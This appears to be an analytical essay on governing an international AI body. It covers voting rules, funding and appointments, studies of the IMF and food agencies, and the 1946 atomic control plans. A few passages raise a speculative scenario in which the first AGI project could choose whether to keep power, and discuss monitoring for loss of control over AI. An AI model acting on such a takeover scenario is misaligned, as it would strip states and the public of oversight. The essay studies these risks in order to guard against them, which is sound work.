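# Keeping an international AI body independent of great powers but answerable to its members

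## The two dangers and the rules meant to prevent them

An international organization is a body that states create by agreement, that operates under international law, and that has at least one organ able to work separately from its members. Guzman (2012), in *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations*, treats these as the usual features and notes that hundreds of such organizations exist. Proposals to add one for AI go back at least to 2018, when France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI. Proposals now differ so widely that "an international AI body" could mean many different things. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers forty-nine proposals under seven models.

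Four kinds of body matter most where control is the issue. An expert panel assesses the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it carries, and publishes reports. An inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep to agreed rules. A licensing authority decides who may train or release an advanced system, or who may buy the chips for it. A joint developer builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. One scheme can combine several of these. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a panel, a standards organization that might also monitor compliance, and a partnership to develop or distribute advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) pairs an inspecting agency with a rule that states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their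 regulation. It also proposes a development project led by the United States with its allies.

The further down that list a body is, the more harm its capture could do. If one government slants an expert panel's report, scientists elsewhere can publish a rebuttal. But Ho and colleagues point out that AI lacks a discipline as robust as climate science, which helps shield the UN's climate panel from the states that nominate its experts. An inspectorate under one state's influence can overlook that state's laboratories and search those of its rivals. A licensing authority in the same position can hold back a rival's whole industry. A state that captured a joint developer could gain the technology itself.

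The danger of a body escaping its members' control also grows from panel to licensing body to joint developer. Governments can ignore a panel that strays from its brief. They cannot so easily ignore a refused licence, and it is unclear what they could do about a developer whose systems had outstripped their own. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI, considers an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capabilities. If the rise were fast and concentrated enough, the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) might be free to choose whether to keep power or give it back to other actors. The note describes this scenario as speculative, but anyone designing a joint developer has to plan for it.

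### Capture and runaway autonomy

Capture means that one or a few states steer a body's decisions for their own ends, against its agreed purpose. Runaway autonomy means that a body acts beyond or against its mandate and its members cannot stop it. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues observe in *Delegation under anarchy* that some critics see institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank as runaway bureaucracies, while others see the same institutions as imperialist tools of the powerful.

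Political scientists usually analyze the problem as one in which a principal (the member states) grants authority to an agent (the organization) conditionally and can revoke it. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "slack" for independent action that the principal does not want. They divide it into shirking, where the agent makes too little effort, and slippage, where it shifts policy toward its own preferences. They use "autonomy" for the room for independent action that remains after the principal has set up its controls, which the agent may use well or badly. Member states therefore have to accept some autonomy if they want an organization at all, and it becomes runaway autonomy when slack occurs and the controls fail.

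The usual protection against capture is insulation, meaning rules or practices that keep member states from directing a body's staff and decisions. The usual protection against runaway autonomy is member leverage, meaning whatever members can use to change or stop a body's conduct, such as money, appointments, votes, territory or withdrawal. Territory gives members leverage because inspectors need entry and data centers need a site. These protections conflict. A director whom nobody can dismiss may disregard complaints from the whole membership as well as threats from a great power. A state that pays two fifths of the budget could stop a rogue body by withholding its share, but it could also threaten to do so over an honest finding it dislikes.

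Guzman argues that the authority an organization needs in order to act "cannot be fully separated from the ability to misbehave". States can guard against misbehavior by giving every member a veto, but that is likely to destroy much of the benefit of creating the organization. They can also keep its remit narrow, and Guzman expects the bodies with the strongest powers to have the narrowest and most clearly defined tasks. A narrow remit looks like a weaker safeguard for AI. Ho and colleagues warn that it will be difficult to decide which systems should fall under international control, since billions of people already use the technology and frontier models soon become widely available.

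Insulation does not always prevent capture either. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, finds that at the IMF a weak executive board and a strong management preserve a back channel through which the United States can control the organization. Shutting the other members out of daily decisions may therefore leave the strongest member as the only one with influence over the staff. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) raise a similar doubt about leverage in *Principal control and the risk of agency slack in international organizations*, where they dispute the assumption that tighter control always means less slack. The effects of insulation and leverage depend largely on the rules used to provide them.

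### Money, appointments and votes

An international body receives money in three main forms, including assessed and earmarked contributions. An assessed contribution is a payment that each member state must make, set by an agreed scale. It gives the secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general or secretary-general, a income it can plan on. Members control this money collectively by voting on the budget, but a large contributor also has leverage of its own because it can pay late or refuse to pay. An earmarked contribution is a voluntary payment for a purpose the donor chooses. A state that fails to persuade the assembly can still fund its preferred program this way, and can stop the next year.

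Self-earned income, from fees, royalties or sales, insulates a body from its members better than any other source, but it makes the body depend on its customers. A licensing authority funded by fees from AI companies would have a reason to keep those companies content. A joint developer that sold access to its models might not need money from any state. Its members would then lose financial control over the body they had most reason to fear.

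Two papers on bodies that would monitor AI developers propose ways to keep funders from influencing those bodies' judgments. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on monitoring for loss of control over AI, warns that institutional priorities tend to follow funding, and prefers philanthropic money that is independent of the monitored companies. It concedes that such money comes mostly from the United States and Britain, which recreates the problem of concentrated influence in another form. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a levy on AI laboratories and large investors, held in a pooled account at arm's length, with two years of funding committed before the body publishes its first judgment. Pooling makes it hard for a payer to buy a particular result, and the advance commitment weakens threats to withhold money. The commitment also means that nobody can use funding to restrain the body for those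 two years.

Appointment rules cover nomination, length of term, renewal and recall. A state that controls who is nominated may not need to control the election. A longer term lets an appointee work longer without seeking support. If terms are renewable, an appointee who wants to stay must please whoever decides on renewal. For example, if a second term needs a two-thirds vote, any group with more than a third of the votes can block it and so has influence over the appointee during the first. Recall lets members remove an appointee before the term ends. A single long term without renewal or recall gives appointees the most independence but leaves members no remedy for a bad choice. Short renewable terms give members more control and appointees less independence. A compromise is to allow recall only for specified misconduct and only after an independent finding, but someone must then appoint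 the people who make that finding.

Bradford, Gadinis and Linos write that states founding an international organization demand leadership positions for their own nationals and voting rules that let them block unfavorable decisions.

Voting rules set how votes are distributed among members and what share of them is required to pass a decision. Each member may have one vote, or the body may use weighted voting, in which members hold unequal votes, for example in proportion to money invested, trade or use of a shared system. Passing a decision may require a simple majority, a supermajority (a required share above one half, such as two thirds or 85%) or unanimity. A veto is the ability of a single member to stop a decision. The treaty may give a veto to named members, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council, or a member may hold so many votes that the others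 cannot reach the required share without it. Some treaties also divide members into groups and require a majority in each.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, reports that of 266 organizations about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. It describes a standard trade-off in which a higher voting threshold better protects members from being outvoted and exploited but makes decisions slower. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but worries the others.

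An organization's voting rules and its staff's powers can vary independently, so Hooghe and Marks (2014) separate pooling, in which states give up the national veto, from delegation, in which they give powers to the staff. For example, an organization may have a powerful secretariat and a veto for every member, or a weak secretariat and majority voting.

### Blocking power and directing power

Blocking power is the ability to stop a decision, and directing power is the ability to have one adopted, in either case alone or with a few others. The sociologist James Coleman (1968) treated the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it as separate quantities in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*. An invented example shows why. Five members, A to E, hold 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10 votes out of 100. The table lists the smallest groups that can block a proposal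 and the smallest that can pass one.

| Share required | Who can block | Who can force a decision through |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | A with any one other member; B and C with either D or E | A with B or C; A with both D and E; B, C, D and E without A |
| 67% | A alone; B and C; B or C with both D and E | A, either B or C, and any third member |
| 85% | A alone; B alone; C alone; D and E together | A, B and C with either D or E |

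At a 51% threshold, A needs one medium-sized partner to pass a proposal, and the other four members together can outvote it. At 67%, A can veto any proposal but needs two partners to pass one. At 85%, A keeps its veto but needs three partners. B and C each gain a veto too, as do D and E if they vote together.

Coleman's measures quantify this. Five members can vote yes or no in 32 possible combinations. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that would fail if it changed its yes to no. Its power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that would pass if it changed its no to yes. At the 51% threshold, 14 combinations pass and 18 fail. A could make 12 of those 18 pass, so its power to initiate action is 67%. That power falls to 45% (10 of 22) at the 67% threshold and about 10% (3 of 29) at the 85% threshold. Over the same thresholds, B's power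 to prevent action rises from 29% (4 of 14) to 40% (4 of 10) and then 100% (3 of 3). At 85%, A has exactly the same power as B on both measures, despite holding twice as many votes. Only 3 of the 32 combinations pass at that threshold, so the body as a whole can hardly act.

The calculations assume that every combination is equally likely, so they reflect the voting rules but not the political ties between members. If D and E always vote with A because they depend on its aid, A controls 60 votes and can pass any decision that needs 51% without persuading anyone else.

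John Maynard Keynes made the same point about thresholds while Britain and the United States were planning the IMF. The Americans, with 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require 80%. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, quotes Keynes's warning that the rule would limit American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. In Leech's reading, the Americans accepted that loss because they did not trust the new institutions. They gave up some power to direct the institutions in return for protection against runaway autonomy. The IMF's present 85% rule differs from the example in that only the United States holds more than 15% of the votes, so no other country has a veto. Whether a high threshold also protects smaller members depends on how the votes are distributed.

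### When nothing happens

Blocking a decision leaves things as they are, which benefits some and harms others. Leech recounts Coleman's example of farmers along a stream. Any one of them can pollute it without asking the others, but a decision to stop the pollution would probably need a majority. Requiring a larger majority would not restrain the polluters, and it would make a decision to stop them harder to pass.

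A veto therefore protects only where doing nothing is safe. If a joint developer needs its members' approval to release a new model, a veto blocks the release, which is the cautious result if the danger lies in release. But if the members must vote to shut down a running system that has begun to misbehave, a veto keeps it running. In an inspectorate, a veto over findings lets the violation continue, and the state most likely to cast it is the violator or a friend. A veto over a director's successor can leave the post empty, and a veto over the budget can close the office. In such cases, blocking power alone is enough for a kind of capture, because a state can demand something in return for its consent.

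Designers can instead let staff decisions take effect at once unless members overturn them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines rapid decisions by a technical body with a later veto for each member of its council. The threshold for overturning a decision then matters as much as the threshold for approving one did before, because a supermajority rule that protects members when they must approve decisions will protect the staff from those members once the staff can decide alone. If the five members in the example needed 85% to reverse a staff decision, A, B or C could each block a reversal that the other four wanted.

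*Who Can Say No?* tests the independence of its proposed body by asking who can remove a member and who pays the members. Those two questions are enough because that body would judge answers from AI laboratories and has no assembly of states. An intergovernmental body needs four questions: who pays, who appoints and removes officials, who can block a decision, and who can force one through. If the answer to all four is the same government, the body is open to capture, whatever its charter says about independence. If the members cannot cut off the money, remove the director, or gather the votes to reverse a decision, the danger is runaway autonomy.

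## What studies of many international organizations have found

Researchers have compared large numbers of international organizations to find out which of the two dangers is more common and how far written rules prevent either. In an influential 1999 theory, Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that international bureaucracies can go wrong by themselves, with no state steering them. As Lall summarizes their reasoning in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), staff have authority because of their legal standing and expertise, and they control much of the information that member states receive. That gives them room to develop bad habits, such as treating rules as ends in themselves, adopting contradictory policies or taking on ever more tasks. Barnett and Finnemore call this "pathology". In later work, which Stone discusses in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), they add that staff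 respond to failure by defining the problem more broadly. They regard these officials as sincere experts, so careful appointments alone would probably not prevent the trouble.

Public choice economists such as Roland Vaubel reach a similar conclusion but take a less favorable view of the staff, expecting them to seek larger budgets and more influence. Both theories imply that more autonomous organizations should perform worse. Lall objects that researchers had tested this only on individual organizations, and that neither theory explains why only some bodies gain enough autonomy to misbehave.

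### Formal and actual autonomy

Lall argues that member states do more damage to international organizations than staff do. States create a body to serve common interests, but as circumstances change, individual members find reasons to use it for narrower ends, and no central authority can make them respect its charter. He therefore distinguishes formal autonomy, the independence written into a body's rules, from actual autonomy, the independence it has in practice. He expects actual autonomy to improve performance and formal autonomy to make little difference.

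To test this, Lall scored 53 organizations on six measures. The first three are whether the staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the agenda for the governing bodies. The fourth is the voting rule, with a full point for majority rule, half a point for a supermajority and none for unanimity. The last two are the share of contributions that comes from non-state donors and the share of income that the organization earns itself. Lall gave each organization a formal score, based on what its charter and rules of procedure allow, and an actual score, based on financial accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. To measure performance, Lall used official ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments, which covered results, costs and responsiveness.

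The scores for formal and actual autonomy matched poorly, with a correlation of 0.35 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In almost four fifths of the organizations, the two scores differed even after rounding. Higher actual autonomy went with significantly better performance in five of six tests, and higher formal autonomy in none. Organizations had more actual autonomy if their work was technically complex, or if they had close and well-resourced partners outside their member governments.

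Lall illustrates the gap with two UN food agencies in Rome, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme (WFP). Both agencies' rules let staff draft the budget and set the agenda, and allow majority votes. But at the FAO, committees of state delegates make most of the proposals, and the governing bodies almost always decide by consensus, even on some matters where the constitution calls for a two-thirds vote. Food-exporting states, above all the United States, blocked staff plans for an emergency food reserve because they feared it would lower prices. From 1980, rich members also cut, delayed or withheld contributions.

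At the World Food Programme (WFP), staff write the plans and the board approves nearly all of them unchanged. During the Cold War, staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies despite informal American opposition. In most of these cases the United States did not block consensus, because it expected to lose a majority vote. The written voting rule therefore had some effect even when no vote was held, but only because members believed the board would hold one.

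The two agencies' sources of income explain little of the difference between them. Over the decade that Lall examined, non-state donors supplied 12% of the FAO's contributions and 15% of the WFP's, and neither agency earned more than 5% of its income itself. The WFP's partners seem to have mattered more. It delivers food through some 1,250 non-governmental organizations, along with businesses and other international bodies. Its partners spent 82 times as much as the WFP itself, while the FAO's partners spent seven times as much as the FAO. Officials told Lall that when a state tries to derail a program, partners provide money and lobby that state's government at home.

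*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) repeated the analysis with 54 institutions, 293 observations and ratings published up to 2018. The correlation between formal and actual autonomy fell to about zero (−0.05). In a model that adjusted for the number of members, their foreign-policy differences and the range of issues each body handled, a typical rise in actual autonomy (one standard deviation) moved an institution from the median performance score to the 74th percentile. The same rise in formal autonomy moved it only to the 52nd.

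These results make it hard to argue that autonomy usually ruins performance, but they are weaker evidence that autonomy causes success. States may reward a successful body by leaving it alone, and private donors may prefer to give to one that is doing well, so success could raise its autonomy score. Lall tried to rule out this reverse effect by using technical complexity to predict autonomy, and the result held. But that method works only if complexity affects performance only through autonomy, which Lall concedes nobody can verify from the data. The later book also says that its tests cannot fully establish cause and effect.

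Another weakness of the ratings as evidence about capture is that donor governments produced them, so a body may score highly because it serves its main donors well. The World Bank ranked first of the 54 institutions, although borrowing countries have long complained that it favors the friends of its creditors. Lall did check for bias toward rich countries, and found that the five governments' ratings agreed moderately well with surveys that included governments and stakeholders in developing countries, with an average correlation of 0.44.

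Older studies were mostly attempts to explain formal autonomy. Lall counts *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), by Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson, among these studies, and uses a definition of autonomy similar to theirs. If Lall's results are right, an index built from charters can capture the rules accurately but give little information about who runs the organization. Such an index would give the FAO and the WFP similar scores.

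### Who designs the rules

The people who write a new body's charter often include officials who want to protect it from governments. *Organizational Progeny* (Johnson, 2014) found that, in a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organizations, staff of existing organizations had helped design about 65%. Their part ranged from supplying information to writing the whole plan. The more these staff set the agenda for the design, the weaker the new organization's formal state controls were across four measures: governments' dominance over funding, oversight meetings, vetoes, and governments' monopoly over who sits as a delegate.

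International officials helped create the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, despite opposition from powerful states. In 1985, staff at the UN Environment Programme wanted an international institution on climate change, but the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. The staff organized conferences with colleagues at the World Meteorological Organization, and the two organizations then set up a climate advisory group without the involvement of states. Governments could no longer avoid having an international body on the subject. The Reagan administration decided that an official panel was better than having only the advisory group, and negotiated a compromise with the two organizations. The two organizations still provide part of the IPCC's funding, which weakens any American threat to withhold money.

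The United States later tried to use its influence over appointments. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration refused to nominate the panel's American chair for a second term and sent diplomats abroad to campaign for an Indian economist, who won and immediately criticized American environmental policy. Johnson counts this as a failed intervention. It did not give Washington control of the reports, but it did remove a chair Washington disliked, which could discourage a successor who wanted a second term.

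*The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a Duck of Minerva blog post on the same research, addresses the objection that staff are influential only where governments care little or could not have kept control anyway. It reports that the pattern holds after allowing for both possibilities. However, Johnson measured formal controls, and Lall's results suggest that these are a poor guide to practice. Johnson's and Lall's findings agree on the WFP. Johnson traces its design, in which the full membership never meets to oversee the agency, to a long campaign by FAO staff.

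Johnson expects the theory to fail when a body bears directly on states' security or survival, because states guard the design of such bodies, and when the states involved are a small, capable and united group, because they can do without outside staff. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is an example of the second case. Wealthy democracies designed it with almost no help from existing organizations and kept tight control of it.

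Voting rules suggest similar caution among states where security is at stake. Forethought summarizes work by Blake and Payton (2015), who recorded the voting rules of about 300 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. Smaller organizations and those concerned with security were more likely to require unanimity. The founding members' level of democracy had no significant effect. These findings concern the rules that states choose, which may differ from the rules that work best. Forethought also reports a survey in which staff at international organizations rated problem-solving higher where the secretariat was autonomous and lower where decisions needed consensus. That agrees with Lall, though staff have an obvious interest in favoring autonomy.

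### Control without votes at the International Monetary Fund

The IMF lends to countries in financial distress, usually in return for promised policy reforms known as conditions. Its voting rules let the United States veto the most serious decisions but don't come close to giving it control. Each member has a quota, similar to a shareholding, based on a formula that combines its economic output, openness, reserves and the variability of its external receipts. Members receive votes in proportion to their quotas, except for about 5% of the total, which is divided equally among them as basic votes. Large members have their own director on the Executive Board, while smaller members form groups that each elect a director to cast their combined votes.

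The United States held about 17% of the votes in 2011. It still has its veto, according to Forethought's January 2026 note. The table shows what a 17% share allows.

| Share required | Decisions | To block, the United States needs | To pass, it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Amendments to the charter; changes to quotas | No partner | Partners with 68% |
| 70% | Investment decisions | Partners with just over 13% | Partners with 53% |
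| Simple majority | Ordinary decisions, including loans | Partners with 33% | Partners with just over 33% |

The 85% rule also protects the American veto. Other members could remove the veto by raising the American quota more slowly than their own or by amending the charter, but either step needs 85% of the votes. As Keynes had warned, though, the rule does not help the United States obtain changes such as a larger fund, and American votes alone cannot stop a loan. With 17% of the votes, the United States looks strong in defending the charter but fairly ordinary in daily lending. Yet Stone said in a talk on *Controlling Institutions* that it "runs the show".

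Stone explains this as a bargain. A state that could manage without an organization will not accept rules under which it might lose on a vital interest. Weaker states will not join an organization that always serves the strongest, and without them it is of little use. So the leading state accepts fewer votes than its power might justify, and the others let it take temporary control when it has an urgent strategic reason. In ordinary times the staff run the organization under its formal rules. The leading state has to use its privilege sparingly, because each use makes the organization less credible to everyone else.

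The American share of the votes has roughly halved since the IMF was planned, which fits this account, but the Executive Board still rarely takes a formal vote. When members look for consensus, influence depends on who can persuade the management before a proposal reaches the board. Loan conditions themselves came about in a similar way. According to Stone, the charter did not provide for them, and the IMF adopted them because the United States insisted, over the objections of the other members.

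Stone's 2008 paper tests the theory on IMF programs from 1992 to 2002. It measures how many policy areas the conditions covered and estimates each borrower's bargaining position from a model of which countries enter programs. Stone found no sign that the staff imposed the widest conditions on the most desperate countries, as they should have if they wanted as much power as possible. He did find that vulnerable countries that received a lot of American aid got narrower conditions, which would be expected if the United States were protecting its clients. Elsewhere the IMF had broad discretion, and it adjusted its conditions to local circumstances and domestic opposition.

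The result is evidence against runaway autonomy and for a limited kind of capture, in which a powerful state obtains exceptions for its friends but leaves the general rules alone. Stone later extended the analysis to loan size and the enforcement of conditions, using the IMF's records of which conditions borrowers met and which it waived. He also used archives, interviews and accounts of the crises in Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Argentina between 1994 and 2001.

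The statistics show that countries close to Washington received better terms when they most needed them, but not that the United States pressed for those terms. One would expect the same pattern if IMF staff guessed American wishes and acted on them unasked. Other researchers accept that politically important countries get favorable treatment but think formal rules explain more of it than Stone allows. The period also matters, because American dominance was unusually strong in the 1990s. Stone expects formal rules to count for more as American power declines.

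Members can also contribute money without gaining votes. When members tripled the IMF's resources in 2009, the money came mainly from the United States, Europe, Japan and China, as lines of credit that did not increase the quotas that largely determine votes.

### How far the findings apply to AI

Most of this evidence comes from bodies that governments had little reason to fear. More than three quarters of the organizations in Lall's first study worked in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or public health. Neither of his samples includes the nuclear or chemical weapons inspectorates. A wasteful food agency can do serious harm, but its members can survive that harm and reform the agency later. The main worry about a joint developer of frontier AI is a rare failure that nobody can reverse, and an average across such bodies is weak evidence about that risk.

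Lall's reasons for trusting staff also depend on staff being weak. Officials who want a larger budget have to satisfy states and other donors, and those who want influence have to persuade governments because they usually cannot compel them. Both pressures encourage staff to do the job well. A joint developer with its own income and a long technical lead might face neither, so the finding that autonomy goes with good performance might not hold for it.

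Technical complexity protects staff from interference because member states cannot easily tell what a proposal would do or whom it would favor. Lall sees this as an advantage because he regards states as the main threat. But in a body that trains advanced AI, complexity could also keep members from noticing a dangerous decision until they can no longer stop it.

A body's autonomy also varies with the kind of work it does. In Lall's second study, bodies that designed programs, ran operations or allocated resources had more actual autonomy, and those that helped states reach agreements had less. Lall attributes this to states being able to monitor some tasks more easily than others. Bodies that monitored compliance also tended to have less autonomy, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once he adjusted for other factors. If AI bodies followed this pattern, an inspectorate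 would be more exposed to interference from its members and a joint developer would be harder for them to control, which in each case is the worse failure for that type of work.

Partners outside government would probably protect an AI body less than they protected the WFP, whose partner charities wanted the food to arrive. An AI body's best-resourced partners would probably be AI companies, which would have their own interest in what it found or licensed. Companies can also exert influence through a powerful member. Park and Stone, in *Lobbying for Conditionality*, found that when American financial firms lobbied in Washington narrowly on banking issues, IMF programs tended to contain more financial and labor-market conditions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that firms can benefit from their home state's informal control of an organization.

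Governments increasingly treat advanced AI as a security matter, and Johnson's exceptions and Blake and Payton's data both suggest that states would therefore write the rules themselves and keep vetoes. Existing UN staff would probably have more say over the design of an expert panel than over that of an inspectorate or a joint developer. The bodies with the most dangerous powers might therefore start with the strictest formal controls, though Lall's work gives little reason to expect those controls to work as written.

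Stone's bargain would be harder to reach in an AI body. At the IMF one state leads, and the others broadly share its economic aims and tolerate its interventions because they are infrequent. In AI both the United States and China could act alone, and neither is likely to accept the other having informal influence over the body. Stone finds that where no single member dominates, a few leading powers negotiate and share informal influence, and that states delegate less when their long-term interests conflict. Two leading states might restrain each other, or they might agree privately to excuse each other's laboratories.

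The exceptions would also do more harm at an AI body than at the IMF. When the IMF is lenient with an American ally, other members lose some money and some confidence in the rules, and they can insist on stricter terms next time. If an AI inspectorate skipped one laboratory for a few months at a leading state's request, stricter inspections afterwards might come too late.

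## The 1946 plan for an atomic authority without a veto

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over an international body that would own a dangerous technology. Only the United States had atomic bombs, but in August 1945 the Soviet Union had begun a crash program to build its own. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose a system of control, and the American government had to decide what to ask for.

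A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how to control atomic energy internationally. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, and its best-known member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN.

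### What the Authority would own and run

The consultants did not trust a treaty that only banned atomic weapons, even with inspectors. Most of the steps in producing fuel for peaceful use are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors at nationally owned plants would have to work out what the operators intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (chapter on functions, Atomic Archive's text) proposes transferring the dangerous work from nations to an international Authority. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its purpose.

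The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines and refineries. It would also operate the reactors and separation plants that make material for bombs, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would research atomic explosives so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some harmless activity dangerous. States and companies could still run research reactors, produce radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power, under license and with fuel leased from the Authority. Its engineers would visit these sites to give advice and would see what was happening there. The consultants expected this to work better than formal inspection, partly because good scientists would rather join a research body than a police force.

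The leased fuel was to be "denatured", meaning altered so that nobody could make a bomb from it. People at the time believed this was technically possible, but it is not, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about AI. The mistake matters because the consultants relied on a clear line between safe and dangerous work to keep the Authority's remit narrow. If they had drawn that line accurately, the Authority would have had to take over more of the industry or accept more risk.

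The report was much vaguer about who would control the Authority. Staff would come from many countries, but the consultants did not say who would appoint the director or how a director could be removed. They suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority much as US congressional committees examine the budgets and conduct of federal agencies. They did not settle how the Authority would be financed at first or which decisions would need the consent of individual states. The Authority would sell by-products and power and lease fuel, so it might eventually have needed little money from its members.

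### Plants spread among countries as a counterweight

In case the arrangement broke down, the Acheson-Lilienthal report calls for a plan to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". The plan would probably be written into the charter. A host nation might help choose the site within its borders, but the choice of host nations would depend on strategy.

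The consultants accepted that the Authority could never defend a plant against the host country's army, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. Protection would come from having similar plants and materials in other countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no immediate advantage. The seizure would also unmistakably warn other countries. The consultants estimated that the seizing country would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war, and the Authority would keep stockpiles small so as not to shorten that time.

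*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts how one member of the group imagined this working. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff and seize a plant. While his scientists spend most of a year working on a bomb, the other members go to war against him with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first.

The arrangement would have restrained the Authority as well as its members. A director who exceeded the mandate would have depended on plants that host governments could occupy at any time. Control of the territory would have given hosts leverage over the Authority without a vote, but a state without a plant would have had neither that leverage nor the counterweight.

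### Why Baruch wanted no veto over punishment

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of any state that illegally possessed a bomb or bomb material, seized a plant, obstructed the Authority or ran a dangerous project without its license.

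The Security Council veto would have let a country that violated the atomic agreement escape punishment if it or a friend held a permanent seat. Baruch proposed removing the veto for these violations and keeping it for everything else. His main argument was that a violator might be able to build a bomb quickly. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. His argument also shows a drawback of spreading plants across countries to balance one another, since each plant would give its host a faster way to build a bomb.

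Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. They accepted that their own plan offered only a warning and thought absolute security was out of reach. The proposal to abolish the veto also reversed American policy. Wu explains that the United States had supported the veto during the Charter negotiations because the administration would not let others order American forces into action without its consent. By 1946, American officials expected any violator to be the Soviet Union or one of its allies. Abolishing the veto would have removed the Soviet Union's power to block action and given the United States the power to direct it for as long as its friends held the majority.

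Some Americans thought Baruch's fight against the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, and even to declare war, whatever the Security Council did. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was "strategically irrelevant". They seem right about open defiance by a great power. In a less clear case, such as a disputed inspection report, an official verdict could have helped persuade hesitant governments to join sanctions, and a veto would have blocked that verdict.

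### The Soviet objections and the Gromyko counterproposal

The Soviet Union expected to be in a permanent minority. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, its delegation's scientific adviser, wrote that any controlling organization would be "in reality, probably… American" (quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, told the Security Council in March 1947 that his country could not count on the goodwill of the control body's majority. According to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he also said that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs. The Soviet Union feared more than punishment, because the Authority would have decided which countries received reactors and fuel. A hostile majority could therefore have held back Soviet industry without finding a violation.

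The other main objection was to the order of events. Baruch's plan would begin with a survey of uranium and thorium, for which foreign geologists would need access to Soviet territory. The Soviet government feared that inspections would show an enemy what to bomb. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its weapons, and could go on making them, until an adequate system of control was working, and it never said when that would be. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ores, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

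The plan abolished the formal veto over punishment, but the United States could still stop the whole scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could abandon the process partway through without losing much.

Gromyko presented a counterproposal on 19 June that reversed the order. States would first agree to ban atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and check compliance, and the veto would remain. No international body would own mines or plants. The counterproposal largely avoided the danger of capture because it gave no international body much power, but it also gave the United States no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union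 was building a bomb. *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report of the July debate, records that the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered with examples of earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells.

The Soviet position shifted somewhat. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. By December, Gromyko had accepted that the control bodies could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", which covered their day-to-day work, but he would not give up the veto over sanctions. Drawing on an earlier history by Bechhoefer, Wu suggests that the Americans may have missed a chance to ask which cases were appropriate, which could have moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the control body's powers.

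### The vote and what followed

On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a New York Herald Tribune article collected in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, Peter Kihss (1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan. But the report went next to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had refused Baruch's proposal to remove the veto from atomic matters, and it could use its veto there to block the report.

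The Council sent the subject back to the Commission in March 1947. A second report in September again won ten votes, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it. In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted it was deadlocked. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan in a non-binding resolution, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped in November. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952, and states created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency five years later.

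### Voting rules or mistrust?

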